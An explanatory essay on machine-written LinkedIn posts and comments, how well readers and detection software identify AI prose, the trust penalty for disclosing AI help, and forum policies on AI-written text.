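Some people on LinkedIn use software that writes and posts comments for them. According to Entrepreneur, their reasons include making themselves more visible and helping a post reach more people, since LinkedIn's software treats many comments as a sign that a post is popular. The automated comments tend to be oddly formal and to summarise the post they appear under. LinkedIn's terms of service already banned such tools, and Srinivasan said in July that the company was blocking hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day.

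In November LinkedIn began to rank suspected AI comments lower and to stop notifying authors about comments they were unlikely to care about. *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that views of such comments fell by more than 20% in testing. In May, when LinkedIn was building its detection software, Entrepreneur reported that the software would look at a comment's wording and at how fast and how often the person comments. Speed and frequency are probably better evidence of AI use than wording, because a person can write a formal summary by hand but can't read and answer 300 posts in an hour.

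Automated comments mislead readers about both the commenter and the post's author. The commenter seems to have read the post and taken an interest in the subject, when she may not know that the comment exists. The author seems to have attracted her peers' attention. If twelve people in data management comment on the colleague's post, a recruiter could take this as a sign that the field respects her, but the comments don't show this if software wrote ten of them.

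A writer for Oktopost, a company that sells social media software, now responds to generic comments with "Thanks for the recap. What's your actual take?" Most of the commenters never reply, and those who answer have no view to offer. But many people don't reply to questions on LinkedIn for other reasons, so silence alone doesn't show that software wrote the comment.

### What likes and views measure

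Reports conflict on how well machine-written posts perform. Dan Roth, LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, told CNN that executives run their posts through Claude or Gemini and then ask his team why the posts did badly. He suggests asking the executives, "Did you enjoy reading this? Do you see yourself in this?" Slashdot's *LinkedIn Fights AI Slop, Now 40% of Its Long-Form Posts* (2026) quotes the interview at length.

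*Nobody on LinkedIn called out my AI slop* describes the opposite experience. Its author posted a model's text and picture without further thought, half hoping the post would flop. It got more likes and views than the author's average post from the previous 12 months. This is only one post, and Roth was describing people who come to his team for help, presumably because their posts failed, so neither account is much evidence about the typical post.

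SteepWorks reports that posts with AI patterns get 47% less reach, which is the number of people who see a post. Even if the figure is right, it is hard to interpret, because LinkedIn deliberately reduces the reach of posts that its software classifies as generic. Low reach may therefore reflect that classification, made before most readers could form an opinion.

Likes and comments are also unreliable measures of what readers think of a post. A friend can like the colleague's post to be kind, and a stranger can like it because he also dislikes the old supplier. An engineer's angry comment about a serious mistake raises the comment count as much as praise does. The reader whose opinion matters most to her might be a manager who reads the post, clicks nothing and remembers her name when a job comes up.

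To measure trust in expertise, researchers would have to ask readers whom they would consult about a data migration, or whom they would interview, and compare the answers with what the authors know. The LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues, which found no average effect of revision by a model, comes closer to this than counting likes does, because its readers judged the authors. But those readers saw only the posts, while a recruiter deciding whom to interview can also look at a candidate's profile and work history, and perhaps ask a mutual acquaintance.

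### What still distinguishes expertise

Details that a reader can check are the best evidence in a post. *I’m Not Gonna Waste Time Debunking Crap on LinkedIn* (2026), by a database specialist, describes an "expertise" post that looks authoritative but contains signs that its author never tested the advice. The specialist could spot these signs by looking a little closer, but a recruiter probably couldn't.

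As the title suggests, the specialist also doesn't want to spend time correcting such posts. So a lack of objections under a technical post doesn't show that experts agree with it, because they may have noticed the mistakes and scrolled on.

A detail can be specific without being checkable. SteepWorks advises prompting a model to "inject first-person specifics" such as named tools, exact numbers and real failures. An author who has moved customer records can supply these herself, but a model can invent them for an author who hasn't, and "400 of our 10,000 records were duplicates" looks the same in both posts. Readers can check more if the first author explains how she found the duplicates. For example, she might say that comparing names and postcodes missed most of them, but comparing phone numbers found them. Another engineer can test that on his own records.

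A record over time is harder to fake than a single post. Anyone can generate fifty posts about databases in an afternoon, but they will all have the same date. If the colleague had written about duplicate records since 2019, her early posts would date from before ChatGPT, and readers could see whether her advice had held up and whether she had changed her mind. Such a record is also decent evidence of interest, because people rarely keep writing for years about something that bores them. But a newcomer who knows just as much has no such record, like the freelancers without a work history.

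LinkedIn's verification badges help confirm that a member is a real person, which is useful against automated accounts. They don't show whether she knows anything about the subject of her post, because she can post text written by a model.

Replies to questions can show understanding that the post doesn't. If a reader asks the colleague what she did when two duplicate records had different billing addresses, she has to know something that wasn't in the post. She could ask a model for the reply, and it would probably produce a sensible general policy, but the reply wouldn't include what her company did or that the finance team had objected. A phone call is a better test than a comment thread because she has no time to consult a model and the other person can follow up on anything vague.

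Work outside the post is usually the strongest evidence of skill. The colleague might have published the program she used to find the duplicates, or the engineers might be willing to say what she contributed. Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on other evidence when cover letters became less informative. A recruiter on LinkedIn can do the same and use the post to decide what to ask about.

Her interest in the subject is harder to judge, because both the post and the published program might help her get a job. Effort that brings her little attention would be better evidence. If a stranger asks about a similar problem under her post eight months later, when hardly anyone else will see the answer, and she replies with four careful paragraphs about phone numbers, she probably cares about duplicate records.

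## Can readers tell that a model did the writing?

Readers would make fewer mistakes about authors if they could tell which texts a model had written. Justis Mills believes that people who pay attention can. If he is right, an author who publishes a model's prose fools only readers who are new to such prose or aren't paying attention.

A reader of Mills's essay objected that the belief that one can recognize AI prose is hard to correct. When Mills sees the usual habits of AI prose in a text and blames a model, the belief seems confirmed, even if a person wrote the text. When a model's text lacks those habits, Mills assumes that a person wrote it and doesn't discover the mistake. The reader recalled people who were sure they could hear the difference between MP3 files and uncompressed music. They could hear it in bad MP3s but mistook good ones for uncompressed files.

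Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone reads 100 machine-written posts in a month. She spots the 30 that have obvious signs and takes the other 70 for human writing. She knows only about the machine-written posts she caught, so her record looks perfect to her even though she missed most of them. Another month of reading will make her more confident without improving her accuracy.

Mills replied that plenty of obviously bad AI prose exists and that its authors don't seem to notice. The objector agreed, but this doesn't show that readers notice AI prose when it is less obvious. To find that out, researchers need blind tests, in which people judge texts without being told the source. In an experiment with texts by people and by GPT-4o, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that participants who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Participants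 who learned the answer after each text became more accurate and better at judging when they might be wrong.

### Ordinary readers

In most blind tests, ordinary readers do little better than chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six earlier experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, were written by a person or a model. They were right 50% to 52% of the time.

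*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Of 24 estimates of how well people identify AI text, only two were clearly above 50%. This count somewhat understates people's ability, because Ramos based the margin of error on the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each judged. In one study, two raters recognised AI-generated application statements 97% and 99% of the time, but with only two raters, the margin of error was too wide for any result to count as clearly above 50%. The larger studies mostly found poor performance too, although 576 Hungarian readers of short narratives were right 66% of the time.

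In the LinkedIn experiment by Joos and colleagues, 214 participants each rated four posts, then saw them again and judged whether a person had written each one without AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 3 had revised three of the four. Participants were right 49% of the time, and tended to assume a human author when they weren't sure. They found revisions easier to spot when the model had received more detailed instructions, even if those included making the post "not sound like AI".

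People will also pick out a text as "human" when all the texts were written with AI. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with the same chatbot and warned half of them that a detector would scan the result. 251 judges then compared pairs of these pieces and chose the one "written by a human", without knowing that both writers had used AI. They chose the warned writer's piece in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach thinks the judges noticed something his measures of style had missed, but with so few writers, one or two good writers in the warned group could explain the result.

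Many readers rely on poor clues. *LLM or Human?* (2026) mentions the assumption that personal pronouns point to a human author. If a model turns someone's notes into a post and invents the line "I was surprised by this result", the post will be less accurate but seem more human to readers who make that assumption.

### People who use models for writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who were much better at recognizing a model's writing. They hired nine freelancers to judge a mix of non-fiction articles, some from publications such as the New York Times and Scientific American and others written by a model under the same titles.

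Four of the nine readers never used models for writing. In a first batch of 60 articles, they judged 57% of GPT-4o's articles and about 52% of the human ones to be machine-written, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five often used models for writing, and they flagged 93% of GPT-4o's articles and about 4% of the human ones. These five then judged another 240 articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro and some that the researchers had disguised by having a model reword them. The majority verdict of the five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

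The experienced users knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also looked for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, and noticed that journalists keep writing "says" where a model switches between "notes" and "explains". The inexperienced readers suspected a model whenever they saw a fancy word or a neutral tone. They also thought people make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, when the opposite is true.

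Individually, the experienced users were less reliable than their majority verdict. One of them took informal writing as a sign of a human author and caught only 17% of o1-pro's undisguised articles and none of its disguised ones. Another watched mainly for overused words and had never used Claude, which overuses different words. In the batch with Claude's articles, this person wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles. All the models date from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same people would do now.

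People who use models a lot probably get their skill from feedback that other readers lack. Those who have a model draft text every day see many sentences that they know a model wrote, including ones without the obvious signs. So Mills may well be right about attentive readers who also use models a lot, at least for fully generated text. The tests don't support the idea that most people can tell when a model did the writing.

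### How detectors work

Some detectors, including the free programs Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, start from how predictable a text is. They use a language model to estimate the probability *p* of each word given the words before it. The simplest version calculates the average surprise over *n* words:

surprise = −(1/n) Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words)

Some detectors use a language model to estimate how unlikely each word in a text is, then average the results. Models tend to choose likely words, so a low average suggests that a model wrote the text. The detector flags any text whose average is below a chosen threshold. It can wrongly flag formulaic human writing, which is also predictable.

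Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero learn which features distinguish human texts from machine-written counterparts by training on large collections of both. Pangram splits a long text into segments, scores each one, and combines the scores into a label such as "human", "mixed" or "AI". Detection can work even across models from different companies because they write in similar ways, as van Nuenen found when three of them rewrote personal stories. However, Shan and colleagues found a consistent style only in fully generated text, and warn that a detector trained on such text may fail on human writing that a model has edited.

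General-purpose models can now also detect AI writing. In May 2026 people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a suspicious prize story. The accusation didn't stand, and the story won the overall prize. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text* that Granta's approach would have worked just a few months later. On 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 55% at judging who had written the prose, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94%.

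### How accurate are current detectors?

The best detectors rarely flag text that a person wrote without AI. Desai and colleagues tested several on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully generated texts. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human texts in English, and Gemini flagged one. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but researchers elsewhere got similar results. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram flagged none of their human-written peer reviews and GPTZero flagged 1%, as reported in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*.

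Researchers mostly take their human-written samples from before ChatGPT, to be sure that people wrote them. Saha and colleagues point out that some of these texts may have been in the detectors' training data, so detectors may make more mistakes on new writing. The false alarm rate also depends on which labels count as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT when it counted only the "AI" label. With GPTZero, also counting "mixed" and low-confidence labels raised the rate about tenfold. Error rates also differ between products. According to *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Originality.ai catches more AI text but also flags more human text, which is a reason for caution about its high estimate for LinkedIn.

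A detector can rarely flag human writing by mistake and still miss much of what models write. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. Pangram 3.3.2, since retired, flagged only one of 5,000 original abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. The misses didn't rise steadily as models got newer. A detector the researchers trained on Meta's earlier models caught over 99% of rewrites by the model just before Muse-Glimmer, but only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the models tested, and a reader seldom knows which model an author used.

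Detectors are least consistent on human text that a model has revised. When Saha and colleagues had models polish human reviews without changing the content, Pangram and GPTZero each labeled about 3% of the results "AI". Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite published abstracts to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewrites of older abstracts and 80% of the rewrites of recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These rates are probably higher partly because the prompt invited more rewriting and partly because the study counted every score of 0.5 or more, whereas Saha and colleagues counted only the "AI" label.

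An author who wants to hide a model's help can often do so. Karr and colleagues ran the rewrites through Undetectable AI, a program sold for this purpose, and the two detectors then flagged fewer than 4% of them. Saha and colleagues disguised reviews with a different method, but Pangram still labeled 93% of them "AI" or "mixed".

Good evidence about non-native English writers is scarcer. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier work in which detectors wrongly flagged these writers more often than native writers. Their own test couldn't show whether this is still true, because it didn't compare the two groups, and published abstracts have usually been through editing that could hide the difference. Karr and colleagues raise the problem but didn't test it. Even a perfect detector could put non-native writers at a disadvantage, because many use a model to translate or correct their English. Saha and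 colleagues found that detectors sometimes labeled human reviews "AI" after a model had translated them.

### The same flag in different places

How much a flag should worry a reader also depends on how common machine-written text is where she found it. Let π be the share of texts that a model wrote, *s* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of human texts that it flags. Then:

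P(machine-written | flagged) = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

This example assumes that a detector flags 90% of machine-written texts (*s*) and 1% of human texts (*f*), and that every text is either fully generated or entirely human. If 400 of 1,000 texts are machine-written, the detector flags 360 of them and 6 of the 600 human texts, so 98% of flagged texts are machine-written. If only 20 of the 1,000 are machine-written, it flags 18 of them and about 10 of the 980 human texts. Only 65% of flagged texts are then machine-written, and about one in three was written entirely by a person.

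The table repeats the calculation with other error rates. The first two rows use the approximate results from Russell and colleagues' first batch, and the last row combines the assumed 90% with Nakajima and Mizuno's single false alarm in 5,000.

| Who or what does the flagging | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Chance a flag is right if 40% are machine-written | Chance a flag is right if 2% are machine-written |
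|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who doesn't write with models | 57% | 52% | 42% | 2% |
| Reader who often writes with models | 93% | 4% | 94% | 32% |
| Detector with 1% false alarms | 90% | 1% | 98% | 65% |
| Detector with 0.02% false alarms | 90% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Around 40% of long posts on LinkedIn are machine-written. If a good detector flags one of them, the flag is very likely to be right, but an inexperienced reader's suspicion raises the probability that a post is machine-written only from 40% to 42%.

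In a field where few people use models, a small difference in a detector's false-alarm rate can greatly change the share of its flags that are mistakes. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pangram found AI-generated text in 105 of 32,516 financial analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024. At one false alarm per 5,000 human reports, six or seven of the 105 would be mistakes. At three per 1,000, Pangram would have flagged about 98 reports even if no analyst had used a model.

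The lack of a flag is weaker evidence of human authorship than it may seem. If 40% of texts are machine-written and the detector catches 90% of them, an unflagged text still has a 6% chance of being machine-written. If the detector catches only 20%, as Pangram did with Muse-Glimmer, the chance is 35%.

### Who had the ideas?

In August 2026 Pangram flagged a Wall Street Journal opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he replied. Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute and notes that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs.

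Pangram and Gigot could both be right, because a person can hold an opinion that a model has put into words. Druckenmiller could also have taken the argument from the model and come to believe it, or approved it after a quick look. The flag fits all of these cases equally well. Karr and colleagues write that detectors pick up a model's traces in the wording, "not ownership of the ideas".

Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens, software to estimate where a text's ideas came from. It reduces the text to an outline of what the author decided to include, such as claims and events, and classifies the outline instead of the prose. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the texts that models wrote from only a topic, but 7% of those they wrote from a full outline of a human-written document. Pangram 4, an AI-text detector, still flagged 92% of the texts written from outlines. These outlines were far more detailed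 than the three bullet points many people would give a model.

In a reverse test, the researchers had 17 computer scientists write 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated stories. Pangram flagged 8% of these stories and IdeaLens flagged 68%. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 detected AI ideas in 98% of such human-written texts, but Gemini 4 Argon detected them in only 30%.

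So a text that a detector doesn't flag can easily contain a model's ideas. The colleague could ask a model to make the case for the new supplier, read its answer, and write her analysis from memory. Pangram would probably label the analysis human-written, which would be correct about the wording, but readers would be wrong to assume that she had worked out the case herself.

Knowing where the ideas in a text came from doesn't show whether the writer checked or believed them. IdeaLens estimated a 98.3% probability that the ideas in Druckenmiller's piece came from AI, but Rajendhran and colleagues say this is not direct evidence of how he wrote it. Even if the estimate is correct, he may have checked the argument against his decades of experience in the markets.

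Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, imagines two researchers who publish identical texts. One let a model construct the argument and accepted it unexamined. The other developed and criticised the same argument in a long exchange with the model, then asked it to write up the result. Any detector, including IdeaLens, must give the two texts the same score. To tell the two researchers apart, a reader has to look at their drafts or their conversations with the model, or ask them to defend the argument.

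## What does AI help cost a writer who discloses it or is found out?

The simplest way for readers to learn how an author produced a text is for her to tell them. But many authors have a reason not to, because readers may think less of a writer or a text when they learn that the writer used AI. This drop in opinion is called the disclosure penalty.

### How large is the penalty?

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona's business school ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and disclosing AI use reduced trust in every one, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed using AI. These figures don't transfer directly to a post at work, because a professor who uses AI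 for grading delegates more than wording. But job applicants who acknowledged using AI for a cover letter were also trusted less.

Schilke and Reimann also tested gentler disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. This is odd, since few people say they mind AI proofreading. Perhaps readers who can't check how much the AI did suspect that it did more than proofread.

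For *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), the same two researchers asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some participants also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a little under half a standard deviation apart. A second experiment with the same design showed the same pattern. But a dismissal letter is close to the worst case for AI help, because the recipient wants to know that somebody thought about it.

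Participants who saw the disclosure also rated the director's way of working as less typical, and the director himself as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think the first judgement leads to the other two, because when something looks unusual, people start to question whether the person is making an effort and means what he says. If they are right, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes routine. The experiment can't confirm that the judgements form in that order, because the researchers measured all three without changing any of them separately.

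The penalty is also an average across people who react differently to disclosure. When Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about a manager who said she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, 54 had no concerns.

The penalty shows little sign of fading so far. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments on creative writing, with 27,000 participants, in which Justin Berg and his co-authors looked for conditions that would remove it. Berg called the penalty "sticky". But the experiments ended in June 2024, when far fewer people used AI every day.

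### Why personal writing suffers most

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, compared the penalty across six kinds of writing. They had 261 people in Japan read texts ranging from an encyclopedia entry about an animal to a letter encouraging a friend in hospital, and rate the author of each. The researchers then told participants that some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, was AI-generated or AI-edited, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, with minor human corrections.

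Across 990 pairs of ratings, participants rated the writer as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable after they were told that AI had been used, and ratings fell further when the stated percentage of AI was higher. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring and likability fell most for social writing, such as letters of thanks. One participant who read an apology labeled 10% AI said that using AI "even just a little" made them question whether the apology was sincere.

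Perceived competence, by contrast, fell less for social writing than for descriptive writing. (Nakano and colleagues write that AI use boosted perceived competence for social writing, but their estimates show only a smaller fall.) When explaining their ratings, participants often complained about lost credibility and expertise if the text was an encyclopedia entry or a policy report, but hardly ever if it was a letter to a friend. Their explanations suggest that people reading a letter want its author to care about them more than to be an expert.

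Participants also complained 132 times about awkward or mechanical style. Another participant, who didn't mind the AI's help, thought the AI's parts contained more technical terms. But the researchers had picked the highlighted sentences at random from text by a single model, so any such difference was a coincidence or imaginary. When an author discloses AI help, readers may therefore notice faults they had missed a minute earlier.

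Of the 929 explanations that participants gave for their second ratings, 532 were negative about the AI's contribution and 339 were neutral or positive. The other 58 came from people who had learned that the text contained no AI writing. Participants who rated their own AI skills highly still lowered their ratings, but by less. This is compatible with what Reimann told Ober, that in his experiments even frequent AI users lost trust.

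The procedure probably exaggerated the effect. If researchers ask someone the same questions twice, with one new fact in between, she may assume the fact should change her answers. A reader who sees a short note about AI at the top of a post has no first impression to revise.

*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) offers another explanation for the penalty for personal messages: readers treat a message with an AI label as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. The experiments used both apologies and messages that blamed someone. If the label weakens good and bad evidence alike, a warm apology should reflect less well on its sender, and a cold accusation should reflect less badly.

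### Readers who already suspect AI

In one experiment, disclosure seemed to raise trust. For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar and colleagues asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to judge research-paper abstracts. Some participants learned whether each abstract came from a person, from a person with a model's edits, or entirely from a model (Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024). The rest had to guess. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

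| Source of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human, edited by a model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

These are rough estimates from a small group, but they don't show a penalty for light or heavy help. When participants who knew the sources saw all three versions of an abstract side by side, they strongly preferred the edited one.

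Readers who had to guess were already thinking about AI, so the experiment compared disclosure with suspicion. The warehouse experiment instead compared disclosure with silence, among people who had no particular reason to think about ChatGPT. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) interprets the result similarly: readers speculate about where a text came from unless a disclosure tells them. Disclosure may therefore do a writer little harm among readers who assume that everyone uses AI, as many computer scientists now do, but it's likely to do more harm in a condolence letter.

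The amount of detail in a disclosure may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news articles with 40 participants, a detailed account of how journalists had used AI lowered trust, but a short disclosure didn't. Participants checked an article's sources more often after either kind. A newspaper's disclosure should arguably encourage this checking, since readers can check a claim without thinking less of the journalist.

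### Suspicion and exposure

Using AI and being suspected of it can have opposite effects on a writer's reputation. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues gave early evidence of this from two randomised experiments with "smart replies", the short answers that messaging programs suggest. The suggestions led people to use more positive emotional language, which should help them get along. But people rated their conversation partners more negatively when they thought they were using them. Some of this effect may arise because people more readily suspect a partner they already find cold.

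Later work on language models also found that readers' beliefs about a text's source changed their opinion of it. Akpinar and colleagues describe a study in which peer reviewers often misjudged whether a paper's authors had used AI, but still considered the papers they suspected less credible. They also cite research in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned where the answers came from.

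Schilke told Ober that trust drops further if someone else reveals the AI use, for example after running a detector, than if the writer discloses it, and called such exposure "the worst possible outcome". An exposed writer has to explain hiding the help as well as using it. If the colleague's manager learned from a detector that a model wrote her analysis, he might also doubt that she had checked the prices, even if she had.

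Outside experiments, the consequences vary widely. Stanley Druckenmiller kept his editor's support after a detector flagged his opinion piece. He had been investing for decades, so readers didn't have to judge his understanding of markets by his prose. His prompt admission may have helped too, because it left nothing more to uncover.

A student has much less to fall back on. In early 2025 the University of Minnesota expelled a PhD student whom it accused of generating exam answers with ChatGPT. According to Akpinar and colleagues, the decision rested on faculty members' judgement that his answers resembled ChatGPT's in style and structure. He said he had used AI only to check grammar, so the accusation is contested. An exam also differs from most writing because its purpose is to test what the student can do.

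A writer who discloses AI help can fare worse than one who is found out. Vanderbilt University disclosed ChatGPT's part in its email about the Michigan State shooting and still had to apologise, whereas Druckenmiller's editor stood by a piece published without disclosure. The difference fits Nakano and colleagues' results, since the email was mainly meant to show that the administrators cared.

### Why silence pays

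Writers who use a model without disclosing it usually benefit from the better prose without being judged less favourably for using AI. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found that readers who knew nothing about a message's source judged its sender about as favourably as readers who knew a person had written it. This was so even though 46% of the 647 participants had themselves used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

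Let *S* be a writer's standing if nobody finds out about the AI help, *D* her standing if she discloses it, *E* her standing if someone exposes her, and *q* the chance of exposure. If she cares only about her reputation, silence pays when:

(1 − q)S + qE > D, or q < (S − D) / (S − E)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that readers would rate the colleague 75 out of 100 if they never found out, 60 if she told them, and 40 if someone exposed her. Her expected rating is then higher if she stays silent, as long as the chance of exposure is below 15/35, or about 43%. For a single post on a work channel, the chance is probably far below that.

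The risk of being found out is higher for people who publish often. If each post carries a 2% chance of exposure, someone who posts every week has about a 65% chance of being exposed at least once in a year. Readers may then reconsider her other posts too, and she could lose the standing she had built with them.

Most writers don't weigh their reputation so coldly, and some disclose because they think they should. But writers and readers disagree about when that is. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 Americans a short description of someone using AI to write and asked whether disclosure was necessary. Participants imagined themselves as either the reader or the writer. The descriptions also varied in four features:

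- whether the writer could have produced something similar without AI
- how much effort she put in
- whether she steered the AI towards a plan of her own or let it take the lead
- how directly she used its text

Writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were 79.7% lower than readers' odds. If 70% of readers thought it necessary, only about 32% of writers would agree. Fang and colleagues present this as the general gap between the two groups, but in their statistical model it applies only when all four features are low, which includes letting the AI take the lead. The model's log-odds coefficient for writers relative to readers is −1.593, but it adds 1.547 if the writer steered the AI, so the gap almost disappears in that case.

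Steering the AI affects readers' and writers' views on disclosure differently. Readers' odds of wanting a disclosure were about 71% lower when the writer had steered the AI, whereas writers, if anything, saw slightly more need for one. So the two groups disagree most about texts like the one-line-prompt post, where readers most want to know about the AI. Fang and colleagues suspect a self-serving bias, in which writers take credit for a good result and underestimate what the AI contributed.

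Both groups saw more need for disclosure when the writer couldn't have managed alone or had used the AI's text almost unchanged. Effort made no clear difference, so the colleague can't assume that two hours of prompting would excuse her silence. The purpose of the text made no clear difference either, but the descriptions covered only evaluation, learning and entertainment. They didn't include an apology or a letter to a friend, where the other experiments suggest that people care most.

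These findings all rest on what people say about imagined situations. Participants who played the writer may also have wanted to appear honest, in which case the real gap is larger. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey of 777 researchers which suggests that people don't disclose because they decide for themselves that their use was appropriate and because they regard AI use as normal. Neither reason involves an intention to deceive, but readers who find out later may think there was one.

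### What other people pay

The first loss is readers' time. Suppose a model expands the colleague's three bullet points into 400 words and 50 people read them. If the extra text takes each reader a minute and a half, they spend 75 minutes in total, perhaps to save her half an hour. Readers who look for a reason behind every sentence spend longer, though she knows of no reason for some of the sentences. A disclosure would at least let readers decide how carefully to read, or ask for the bullet points.

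People who write without AI can pay as well. Zhu and Molnar describe how a sensible reader should judge a writer when the source of a message is uncertain:

I(uncertain) = p(human) × I(human) + p(AI) × I(AI)

Here *I* is the reader's impression and *p* is the probability of each source. Suppose a reader would rate a sender 70 for writing a message unaided and 50 for generating it with AI, and thinks that 40% of such messages come from AI. The reader should then rate a sender 62 when the source is unknown. General suspicion about AI use therefore lowers the rating of someone who wrote every word by 8 points, while someone who hides AI help still gets 12 points more than someone who admits it.

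Zhu and Molnar found that most people don't reason this way yet. Participants judged a message's sender too favourably even after being reminded that the message might come from AI. But some readers are far more suspicious. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research showing that readers become distrustful when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human writing, as on Amazon and increasingly on LinkedIn. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, participants made 32 guesses about abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT, and 18 of those guesses were that a model had written or edited the abstract.

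University students can be punished on suspicion of using AI. Molnar told the University of Michigan that instructors' vigilance can "slide into full-on paranoia", and pointed to lawsuits against colleges over students who failed courses or were expelled on that suspicion.

Authors who wrote without AI can try saying so. Some participants in Nakano and colleagues' study thought more highly of an author after learning that the author had not used AI, and the researchers compare this to the extra value people place on handmade goods. But someone who used a model can make the same claim just as easily.

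Non-native writers have the hardest choice. Suppose the engineer who knows most about the duplicate records is fluent in Polish but writes English slowly and awkwardly. With a model's help, he can join a written discussion that he would otherwise leave to colleagues who know less. This benefits them as well as him. Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with job and start-up pitches suggests that AI can make the expertise of people like him easier to recognise.

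A non-native speaker who discloses AI help risks a penalty that a native speaker with the same ideas wouldn't face, but hiding the help risks exposure. Writing without help doesn't fully protect against suspicion either. One participant in Akpinar and colleagues' study first took a human-written abstract for the work of a non-native speaker, then decided that its structure suggested AI writing.

Writers who say exactly what the model did may be judged less harshly. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found AI-assisted apologies less sincere and were less willing to forgive, but reacted less negatively when the writer had used AI only for translation or grammar. Schilke and Reimann's participants still lost some trust in people who mentioned only proofreading, so being specific probably reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. Nakano and colleagues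 suggest that non-native writers could explain that they used AI to overcome a language barrier. This might win readers' sympathy, but they didn't test it.

The engineer could also post his Polish draft under the English version. Few of his colleagues could read it, but any of them could have it translated again and check that the point about phone numbers was his.

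## Which rules help readers know whose thinking they are reading?

If authors each decide what to disclose, a post without a notice could be entirely the author's work or entirely a model's, so several forums and platforms have made rules. Some ask authors to vouch for a model's text, others mark or label it, and the newsletter platform Substack lets readers check for themselves.

### Vouching for a model's text

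The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, proposed requiring people to improve a model's text before posting it, for instance by checking that its references exist. Readers spend time on a comment because they assume its author made an effort, so Gwern argued that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it.

LessWrong took a similar approach in March 2025 with its *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. Established users could post a model's text if they had added significant value, verified and understood the information, and vouched for all of the text. A rough guideline was to spend at least one minute per 50 words. The colleague would spend at least eight minutes on her 400 words, long enough to read them four or five times. First-time writers couldn't use any AI text.

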